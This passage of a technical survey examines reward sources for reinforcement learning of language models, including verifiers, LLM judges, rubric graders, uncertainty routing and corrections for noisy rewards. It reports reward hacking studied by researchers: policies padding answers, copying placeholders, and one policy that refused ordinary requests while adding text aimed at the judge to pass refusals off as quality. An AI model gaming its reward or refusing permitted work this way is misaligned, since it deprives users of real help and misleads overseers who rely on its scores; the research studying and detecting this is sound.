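The lower bound keeps short, empty answers from getting the bonus, and the upper bound keeps the policy from drifting towards longer, more predictable text. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original policy, was much less effective. When it was strong enough to restore quality to 3.98, constraint satisfaction was only 23.0%.

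Across the five policies, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality about where it started, at 4.59. The gain in constraint satisfaction was only 43% of the gain from training with the verifier alone, but some of the verifier's gain came from answers like "config". On three benchmarks that grade responses against lists of criteria, the policies trained with CALIF beat the untrained policies on 40 of 45 measures, compared with 14 for the verifier-only policies.

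The upper bound is crude because it comes from one sampled answer to the request alone. A second sample from the same policy would exceed it about half the time, so ordinary answers can get a reward of zero. Constraints usually make answers less likely, which should limit this problem, and the results barely changed when Yoon and colleagues estimated both bounds from eight samples. A deeper limitation is that the original policy sets the standard, so an answer better than its usual ones gets no bonus if that policy gives its wording a low probability.

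### Adding a judge's score to the verifier

A more obvious way to cover what the verifier misses is to add a reward source that rates the whole answer. Pyatkin and colleagues used a learned reward model for this. An answer that passed the verifier gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, roughly its average score, and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was 30, compared with 44.6 from training with the verifier alone.

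Yoon and colleagues used a similar rule with an LLM judge as the baseline for CALIF:

reward = verifier reward + 0.1, if the verifier reward is above 0 and the judge's score is above a threshold

Otherwise the answer gets only the verifier reward. The threshold is the judge's average score on the training data. Once an answer passes it, the policy gains nothing by raising the judge's score further. The judge was the original policy in one version and a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in the other.

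| Policy | Source of the bonus | Constraints satisfied | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Policy as its own judge | 28.1% | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Stronger judge | 26.9% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | CALIF | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Policy as its own judge | 39.3% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Stronger judge | 41.0% | 5.32 |

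CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B, counting these two measures and nine from the other benchmarks. It also needs no judge during training. The result for Tülu 3 is fairly convincing, but some of the leads for Qwen3-4B are tiny. Yoon and colleagues tried several bonus sizes for CALIF but report only one for the judges, so a better-tuned judge reward might close the gap.

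### The same prompt as reward and test

Three of the four policies trained with a judge scored higher on quality than the corresponding CALIF policy. This is weak evidence that their answers were better, because the same prompt produced their training and test scores. Each score is a single number covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. A policy trained on that number might learn to pad its answers to seem deeper, and the padding would also raise its test score.

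The test used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a trick that fools only the training judge shouldn't raise the test score. But two models can interpret the same prompt similarly and share a preference for padding. Nobody knows how much of the lead this explains. The Tülu 3 policy that judged itself scored low, so sharing a prompt doesn't guarantee a high score. CALIF never used the judge's scores in training, so its quality scores don't have this problem.

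In *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), an answer earned a reward during training only if it passed verification and a judge agreed that it fulfilled the user's intent. The researchers tested for shortcuts separately, using trap instructions that the policy got no reward for avoiding. One trap asked for a blog title in double angle brackets, with the word "title" as a placeholder, and a program checked whether the policy had just copied the placeholder. Adding the intent check lowered the rate of such shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. In training with scripts alone, the rate peaked at 65.7%. The traps can only catch shortcuts that the researchers thought of.

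### Learning the missing part from human examples

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use human demonstrations to address a similar gap. They train a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell the policy's outputs from human ones. The reward is the verifier's result multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that the output is human.

In their bug-fixing experiment, unit tests accept any program that works, even if the policy rewrote it from scratch. Training on the tests alone led to such rewrites, although the prompt asked for a small correction. With the discriminator, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone, and the edits stayed close in size to human edits.

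Another experiment used story writing, where an LLM judge supplied the main reward by comparing each story with a human one. The final test used a different judge and prompt, which makes its result more trustworthy than scoring the stories again with the training setup. The policy trained on the judge alone won slightly more of these comparisons, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the mix of styles closer to that of the human stories.

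Damani and colleagues didn't test requests with constraints like the tenant's. Their method would need a collection of good human answers to such requests, whereas CALIF needs only the original policy. But the human answers could set a higher standard than that policy's own writing.

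## Open-ended answers: reward models and judges without a verifier

A program may be unable to check the response to a request for a story, an essay or medical advice, so the reward has to come from a learned reward model or an LLM judge. Researchers evaluate that model or judge by comparing it with human labels or with a judge they believe is stronger. Both standards are less reliable than an answer key, because people often disagree about which of two essays is better, and a stronger judge may share the weaknesses of the model being evaluated.

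### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A reward model scores a response in a single pass, which makes it fast. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict is often more accurate but much slower. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. A reward model compares the policy's answers in pairs, and DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judges the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain.

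This requires a measure of the reward model's uncertainty, which is difficult to get from traditional reward models. If five of them give the same answer different scores, the differences may reflect uncertainty about the answer or just a constant offset between their scores for that prompt, which training leaves arbitrary. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem with a *pairwise* reward model, which reads two answers together and predicts the difference between their rewards.

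A comparison can be hard because the two answers are about equally good, and then a second opinion adds little. It can also be hard because the pair is unlike the reward model's training data, and here a stronger judge should help. The method they chose, SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process), gives a separate measure of this second kind of uncertainty. The network turns each pair into a vector of features φ and computes a raw difference g from it. After training, one more pass over the training data produces a matrix Σ that records how well the data covered each direction in feature space. For a new pair, the uncertainty u and the predicted difference p are

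u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ) and p = g / u

where λ is a scaling factor. The term φᵀΣφ is small for familiar pairs and large for unfamiliar ones, so u starts near 1 and grows as the pair gets stranger. A raw difference of 2 means an 88% chance that the first answer is better when u is 1, and an 81% chance when u is 1.4.

If u is above a threshold, the pair goes to the judge, which picks the better answer or declares a tie. A tie counts as a difference of 0 and a win as ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is a small number. The training algorithm, RLOO, then gives each answer an advantage equal to its average difference from the other answers to the same prompt.

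Suppose the reward model scores an answer above its three rivals by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, so its advantage is the average, 0.6. If the third pair is uncertain and the judge prefers the rival, that loss counts as −4.6 with ε = 0.01, and the advantage becomes (0.5 + 0.8 − 4.6)/3 = −1.1. One verdict from the judge can outweigh several from the reward model, so the method relies heavily on the judge being right.

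Xu and colleagues trained the reward model on 6,766 human preference pairs and tested it on two benchmarks of such pairs. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
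| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge closes 69% of the gap between the reward model and the judge, while sending random pairs closes about 45%. Selecting by uncertainty reduces judging time less than it reduces the number of calls, because the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, judging the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took about nine minutes, as long as judging a random 42.5%. For equal time, selecting by uncertainty had an advantage of 1.5 points.

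The measure can't detect a mistake on a pair that looks familiar. RM-Bench has a hard subset that tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content when the style is misleading. The reward model judged only 44.9% of the pairs in this subset correctly, worse than guessing. Sending 44% of all pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the subset to 65.3%, still far below the judge's 78.9%. Many of the remaining errors must therefore be on pairs that fell below the threshold.

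Having the judge decide uncertain pairs improved the trained policy modestly. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, the win rate rose from 24.5% to 28.1% with the reward model alone and to 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs. When the judge decided a random 17.5% of pairs instead, the win rate was 28.5%.

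Sending a random 6.4% to the judge gave 26.5%, lower than using no judge, even though the judge is more accurate on average. Either the large weight of the judge's verdicts hurt, or differences of one or two points are noise. If they are noise, the 1.7-point gain from routing may be noise too.

Routing also has less effect in training than the benchmarks suggest. A threshold of 1.30 sent more than 40% of benchmark pairs to the judge but only 9.0% of pairs in training, presumably because the policy's own answers were more like those the reward model was trained on.

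### Small judges trained by a gold judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold-standard judge, treating its scores as correct by definition. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these examples. They then trained policies with rewards from the small judges and had the gold judge score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

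The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The standard reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning and scores (*distillation*), then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that decreased as the squared error of their score increased. Agreement with the gold judge was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

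| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge (alpha) | Gold judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rises, then falls |
| The same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 0.897 | Rises, then falls |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, without distillation | 0.851 | Stays low or falls |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, with distillation | 0.859 | Rises to a high level |
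| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, with distillation | 0.893 | Rises to a high level |

With every non-reasoning judge, the training reward climbed, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the gold score eventually dropped. A larger judge only delayed the drop, and a penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't prevent it. Agreement on ordinary responses poorly predicted how well a judge would work in training, as with the fine-tuned judge in mathematics. The judge with the highest alpha in the table led to reward hacking, while a much smaller one with a lower alpha did not seem to.

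The gold scores of the apparently successful runs rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very fast. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs of the policy from one of these runs, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It refused ordinary requests and added text, aimed at the judge, to justify the refusal and present the response as high quality. The researchers inspected over 100 examples and found the same strategy throughout. The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against such outputs, and several attempts to strengthen the prompt failed.

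The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to the baseline model's about 90% of the time. That score placed the policy just above DeepSeek-R1, although it has only 8 billion parameters and refuses to write. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compares two responses, used a similar strategy and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, which may have made the strategy more likely to transfer.

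The reasoning judges did not stop reward hacking, and the gold scores alone would have hidden it. Distillation may have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its strengths, so a policy that learned to fool the copy could also fool the original. This would also explain the third row of the table, where, without distillation, the policies' tricks worked only on the small judge and the gold score revealed them.

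### Rubrics and a panel of judges

Asking a judge narrower questions can also make it more reliable. A *rubric* lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the rubric from a reference answer and mark each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In one version of the method, a judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. If three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first and last, the reward is 0.7.

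In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubric-based rewards and compared the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At each checkpoint, they computed the weighted share of criteria newly credited to the policy in the past 25 steps that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28%. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off.

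Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same climb on medical questions. The problem also appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The paper reports false-positive rates of 10.3% and 19.8%, but these are shares of all criteria, since they add up to 100% with the agreement and false-negative figures. GPT-4o-mini must therefore have accepted a higher share of the unmet criteria.

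The panel's verdicts are less reliable than this comparison suggests. Mahmoud and colleagues tested all the judges against medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80, so when it disagrees with the panel, there is no strong reason to assume the panel is right. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their exploitation rates as lower bounds because all three members had to reject a criterion, but that doesn't follow if the three make the same mistakes. The rise in the exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini is stronger evidence than the level under GPT-OSS-120B, particularly since HealthBench scores fell too.

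The training judges' apparent mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting up criteria that have several parts should prevent some mistakes in the first group.

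Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the test compares the average log-probability per token of those answers with and without the rubric. If it is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward, by contrast, was highest at or near the end of every run, even when the panel's score had already started to fall.

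*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also tracks reward hacking with a stronger judge from another model family. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove a growing gap between their scores. That is true, but a judge's bias may not be fixed. In Li's study of coding agents, the judges' false-accept rates varied between agents. The gap can also stay small because the policy fools both judges, as in the gold-judge experiment. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plants biases in a rubric judge, so researchers know in advance what a policy could exploit.

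### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses became almost three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain and only 9% on correctness or things to avoid, so the policy could easily earn credit by adding material. It's much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could be wrong or bloated.

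This result resembles that of the policies in instruction following that met every constraint but gave useless answers, though the evidence is weaker. The panel's prompt without a rubric included instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. These instructions are reasonable, but they favor the untrained model. HealthBench favors the trained policy, but about three quarters of its weight is also for things an answer should include. A blind comparison by doctors would help settle which model gives better advice.

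### Two judges in the training loop

The panel checked the policy but did not affect its rewards. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used several judges for the reward itself. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The difference between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one.

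Averaging two judges didn't beat using the better one alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone led to a score of 0.296, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone to 0.338, and the average of the two to 0.307. The researchers therefore added two refinements, which they tested together on DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini.

The first gives more weight to judges that are more confident. Each judge rates the whole response from 1 to 5, and the probabilities it assigns to the five digits give an average rating and a variance. Its weight is 1/(1 + variance). If one judge puts all its probability on 4, its weight is 1. If another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, its average is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is the weighted average, (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 = 3.67, which is divided by 5 to give a reward of 0.73.

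The second refinement drops a rollout if the judges' ratings differ by more than a set amount, 1.2 points in the medical runs. The rollout gets the average reward of the others in its group, so its advantage is zero.

Confidence alone isn't enough, because a judge can be confident and wrong. In one ethics question, the policy had to say whether others may overrule a child who doesn't want to give her mother bone marrow. The correct answer under the rubric was no, but the policy answered yes. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5 on average, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96. An average that close to the maximum leaves almost no room for variance, so GPT-4o-mini would get nearly full weight and the combined rating would be at least 3.4. Dropping the rollout prevents this, but then the policy isn't penalized for contradicting the rubric.

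Such disagreements were almost entirely one-sided. In four runs with these two judges, the filter dropped about a quarter of 25,600 rollouts, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of the dropped rollouts. The spread between the judges therefore mostly shows where GPT-4o-mini was much more lenient than the other judge. In both reported examples, the stricter judge applied the rubric correctly, so a third verdict might recover useful signal from the rollouts the filter drops.

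GPT-4o-mini also supplied the HealthBench scores, which might favor policies trained with it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues therefore had GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different developer, regrade the same responses:

| Judges used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, both refinements | 36.35 | 35.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 |
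| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 |

The policies trained with OpenAI judges scored 3 to 5 points lower under the independent grader, while the other two dropped by less than 1 point. The policy trained with the pair of judges still ranked first, and calling both judges cost about a quarter as much as calling GPT-4o.

The method was fragile, however. On half of the HealthBench prompts, lowering the threshold for dropping a rollout from 1.2 points to 1.0 reduced the score from 0.365 to 0.235, which is worse than the untrained policy's score on the full set. With whole-number ratings instead of confidence weights, the same pair scored 0.295, well below either judge alone. These swings suggest that results vary a lot between training runs, but the HealthBench intervals reflect only differences between prompts. On graduate-level science questions, where the researchers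 did train each policy five times, the pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Length affected the comparison too. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, 97% of responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before. That policy scored 0.322 when it could write long answers and 0.208 when the limit was applied on a sample of prompts. Adding a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini cut the average response length by more than half and raised the score on the same sample from 0.296 to 0.314.

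### What DeepSeek reports about its own judge

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used the model to judge its own answers to open-ended questions, combining several votes to make the verdicts more robust. The evidence for this choice is the model's accuracy on RewardBench, which was 87.0% with a single verdict and 89.6% with a majority vote of six. These figures measure how often the judge ranks two answers correctly, so they don't show that its scores are calibrated.

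These scores are also weak evidence of how reliable the judge would be as a reward. The small reward model that Xu and colleagues trained scored 87.3% on RewardBench, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 did when giving a single verdict, but it did worse than chance on the hard part of RM-Bench.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the mixed-task reinforcement learning stage used for earlier models with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist for each domain, using GRPO with prompts and rewards chosen for that domain. The final model then generates its own answers and learns to match the specialists' predictions on them. A judge's score for an essay and a test result for a program therefore no longer have to serve as rewards in the same run, though any mistakes the specialists learned from their rewards can still pass to the final model.

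## What reward errors do to training, and how sources are combined

Some policies in these studies learned well from rewards with many errors, while others collapsed under judges that had seemed more accurate. Whether the policy can influence the errors explains much of the difference. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that depend on how an answer is written can change what the policy learns.

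### Errors that depend only on correctness

Suppose a source's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. The acceptance-rate equation from the comparison of agent versions then also gives the expected reward of a single answer. With F for the false-accept rate, J for the Youden index, and c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

expected reward = F + J × c

With a false-accept rate of 5% and a false-reject rate of 20%, the expected reward is 0.05 for a wrong answer and 0.80 for a correct one, so J, the difference between them, is 0.75.

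The training algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share p of the answers is correct, the expected mean is F + J × p, and

expected reward − expected mean = J × (c − p)

F no longer appears. A perfect source would give c − p, so the noisy source moves the policy in the same average direction, but 25% less far. A higher learning rate could make up for that.

Individual updates become less reliable. If all eight answers to a prompt are correct, a perfect source produces no update. The noisy source accepts all eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and otherwise it pushes the policy away from some correct answers at random. These pushes cancel on average, but averaging them out takes more rollouts. When half the answers are correct, the rewards vary about as much as with a perfect source, but the signal is only 0.75 times as large, so training needs roughly 1.7 times as many rollouts.

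### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

In the next example, the error rates are still 5% and 20%, but the errors follow a pattern. The source always accepts wrong answers that begin with a certain phrase, and it usually rejects angles given in degrees.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Accepted | Expected reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in radians | 37.5% | 100% | +0.575 |
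| Correct, in degrees | 12.5% | 20% | −0.225 |
| Wrong, ordinary | 47.5% | 0% | −0.425 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 2.5% | 100% | +0.575 |

The policy now receives as much reward for using the phrase as for giving a correct answer in radians. As it uses the phrase more often, the false-accept rate rises from 5% towards 100%, so the rate measured before training is no longer accurate. The penalty for answering in degrees does less harm because answers in radians are still correct.

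*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues) expresses this extra push as the covariance, among equally correct answers, between the verdict and the direction in which each answer moves the policy. This covariance is zero when the errors are random.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. For a single prompt, this doesn't change the direction of the average update if errors depend only on correctness. It does change how much each prompt counts, because the errors affect the standard deviation too. Here is the strength of the signal for the source with error rates of 5% and 20%, relative to a perfect source and assuming large groups:

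| Share of correct answers | Mean subtracted only | Also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 68% |
| 50% | 75% | 76% |
| 90% | 75% | 50% |

Easy prompts lose the most weight in a batch update when the reward source rejects correct answers. If 90% of the answers to a prompt are correct, about two thirds of the rejections are mistakes. These mistakes inflate the standard deviation of the rewards, so the prompt gets less weight than it would with a perfect source.

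Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges rare mistakes. If all eight answers are wrong and the source accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.875 if the algorithm only subtracts the mean. Random false acceptances favor different kinds of answers, but those triggered by the phrase from the example favor the same kind each time. The division can't correct this bias, because it multiplies every advantage in the group by the same positive number.

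### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for a source with known error rates. The *backward correction* solves the first equation above for c:

corrected reward = (reward − F) / J

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to one answer at a time. With error rates of 5% and 20%, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 1.267 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.05) / 0.75 = −0.067. The averages come out as they should:

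- correct answers: 0.80 × 1.267 + 0.20 × (−0.067) = 1
- wrong answers: 0.05 × 1.267 + 0.95 × (−0.067) = 0

The correction doesn't identify which verdicts were mistakes, so a correct answer that the source rejects still gets a reward of −0.067. It also becomes unstable when J is small. With a J of 0.1 and a false-accept rate of 45%, the reward would be 5.5 for an accepted answer and −4.5 for a rejected one.

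The *forward correction* needs only the false-reject rate, here 0.2. It sets the advantage of an accepted answer to that rate, 0.2, and of a rejected answer to the rate minus one, −0.8. The average advantage is 0.80 × 0.2 + 0.20 × (−0.8) = 0 for a correct answer and 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × (−0.8) = −0.75 for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities must add up to one.

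Both corrections only rescale or shift the original reward, so ordinary GRPO would cancel them. Cai and colleagues point this out and avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the backward version, they subtract the average of the other answers' corrected rewards and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. In the forward version, they don't subtract the group average.

Even then, under their own noise model, neither correction changes the average direction of the update, which was already right. If F and J are the same for every prompt, F cancels in the subtraction and dividing by J only changes the step size. The forward weights equal the reward minus 0.8, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected update. The backward correction could do more if error rates differed between kinds of problem, since each kind could then have its own J.

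The practical difference is the size of individual updates. If the source wrongly accepts one answer in a group of eight wrong ones, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO but only +0.2 under the forward correction. If the source rejects all eight, GRPO gives no update, while the forward correction pushes the policy away from all of them.

In one experiment, Cai and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards used to train a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The false-accept rate was 20%, and the false-reject rate was 5% or 45% depending on the answer's format. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered the model's average score on six benchmarks from 20.3 to 17.6. Training with the backward correction instead raised it from 20.3 to 31.2, and the forward correction raised it to 31.9. In another run with artificial noise, uncorrected training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's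 score on a school science test from 73.9 to 43.9, while either correction kept it at about 74.

These effects are large for methods that shouldn't change the average direction. The corrections probably help because they avoid dividing by the standard deviation. With a false-accept rate of 20%, 83% of groups with eight wrong answers contain at least one false acceptance, and GRPO turns each of these groups into a large random update. The forward correction worked about as well when the researchers gave it rates between 10% and 30% instead of the true 20%, which suggests that the exact rate matters little. Replacing the rate with an arbitrary constant would test whether the benefit comes from avoiding the division.

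The artificial noise had the same false-accept rate for every format, so it left out the most dangerous case, in which a particular phrase or style makes a wrong answer more likely to pass.

### Estimating the false-reject rate during training

In real training the false-reject rate is unknown, and it changes with the policy. Cai and colleagues estimate it with "appeals". At each step, they send a random tenth of the answers that the rules reject to TinyV, an LLM verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. They then multiply the number it accepts by ten to estimate the total number of false rejections.

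Suppose a batch has 1,000 answers, of which the rules accept 400 and reject 600. TinyV rechecks 60 of the rejections and accepts 10, so an estimated 100 of all 600 rejections are false. The false-reject rate is then 100 / (100 + 400) = 20%. The new running estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of this figure, which smooths out chance variation.

The calculation assumes that every answer the rules accept is correct and that TinyV makes no mistakes. If TinyV wrongly accepted five more of the 60, the estimate would rise to 150 / 550, or 27%.

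The table shows average scores on the six benchmarks. "Appeals alone" means that answers accepted on appeal get the full reward but the update is otherwise uncorrected.

| Policy | Before training | Rules | LLM judge | Appeals alone | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
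| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but when each policy had eight attempts per problem, it was slightly behind the rules for two of the four policies. Appeals alone did worse than the rules for three policies, whereas the cascade that Huang and colleagues tested improved on its rules. One difference is that the cascade's judge rechecked every rejection. When only a tenth of rejections are rechecked, most false rejections remain, and equally good answers can get different rewards by chance.

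The LLM verifier was also unreliable. On 500 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rules rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the LLM verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. One of the answers it accepted contained only a miscopied problem and a long row of empty answer boxes.

Such mistakes appear to have badly distorted the estimate for the smallest Qwen model. Appeals covered 9.3% of all rollouts, and TinyV overturned 27% of those it checked. If the run used the standard rate of one appeal for every ten rejections, the rules rejected about 93% of rollouts and accepted 7%, and the estimated false rejections came to about 26% of rollouts. That implies a false-reject rate near 78%, compared with the 7% to 14% that Huang and colleagues measured for mathematics checkers. The gain is therefore hard to credit to an accurate estimate of the false-reject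 rate.

### Accepting an answer if either source accepts it, or only if both do

Another approach is to add a second reward source. The verifier from the first section accepts 86% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones, while the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Suppose first that their errors are independent.

If one acceptance is enough, an answer fails only when both sources reject it. This happens to 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.7% of correct answers and 0.995 × 0.95 = 94.5% of wrong ones, so the false-accept rate is 5.5%. If both sources must accept, recall is 0.86 × 0.95 = 81.7%, and the false-accept rate is 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.025%.

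| Rule | Recall | False-accept rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 86% | 0.5% | 0.86 |
| Judge alone | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Either accepts, independent errors | 99.3% | 5.5% | 0.94 |
| Both accept, independent errors | 81.7% | 0.025% | 0.82 |
| Either accepts, greatest overlap | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Both accept, greatest overlap | 86% | 0.5% | 0.86 |

If the errors were random, rewarding any answer that either source accepts would give the strongest training signal, because this rule has the highest Youden index. But a policy that can influence the errors then needs only one source to accept a wrong answer. If both sources must accept, a wrong answer earns reward only when both make an error on it, although more correct answers lose their reward.

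The last two rows use the greatest possible overlap from the first section. With that overlap, accepting on either verdict is the same as using the judge alone, and requiring both to accept is the same as using the verifier alone. The false-accept rate for requiring both rises twentyfold, from 0.025% to 0.5%.

Measuring how much a combination helps requires counting the correct answers that both sources reject and the wrong answers that both accept. If only one wrong answer in 4,000 (0.025%) gets past both sources, a small labelled sample probably won't contain any. The count also applies only to the policy that produced the sample. In the experiment with a gold-standard judge, one policy learned a strategy that fooled several judges, including one not used in its training.

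*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) suggests reducing reward noise by choosing judges that agree with each other or combining judges that disagree. But judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

The rules also differ in how many answers the judge must check. If acceptance by either the verifier or the judge is enough, the judge checks only the answers the verifier rejects. If both must accept, it checks only those the verifier accepts. The verifier rejects 57% of answers and accepts 43% when half are correct, and rejects 91% and accepts 9% when a tenth are correct.

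### Ranking answers within the verifier's verdicts

Combining yes-or-no verdicts still gives no signal when every answer in a group gets the same verdict. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), which uses a reward model to rank the answers the verifier accepts and, separately, those it rejects.

They first compared reward sources on 750 answers to mathematics problems whose solutions are hard to check by program:

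| Source | Recall | False-accept rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify as a library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Math-Verify as adapted in verl, a training library | 68.4% | 0% | 0.68 |
| general-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
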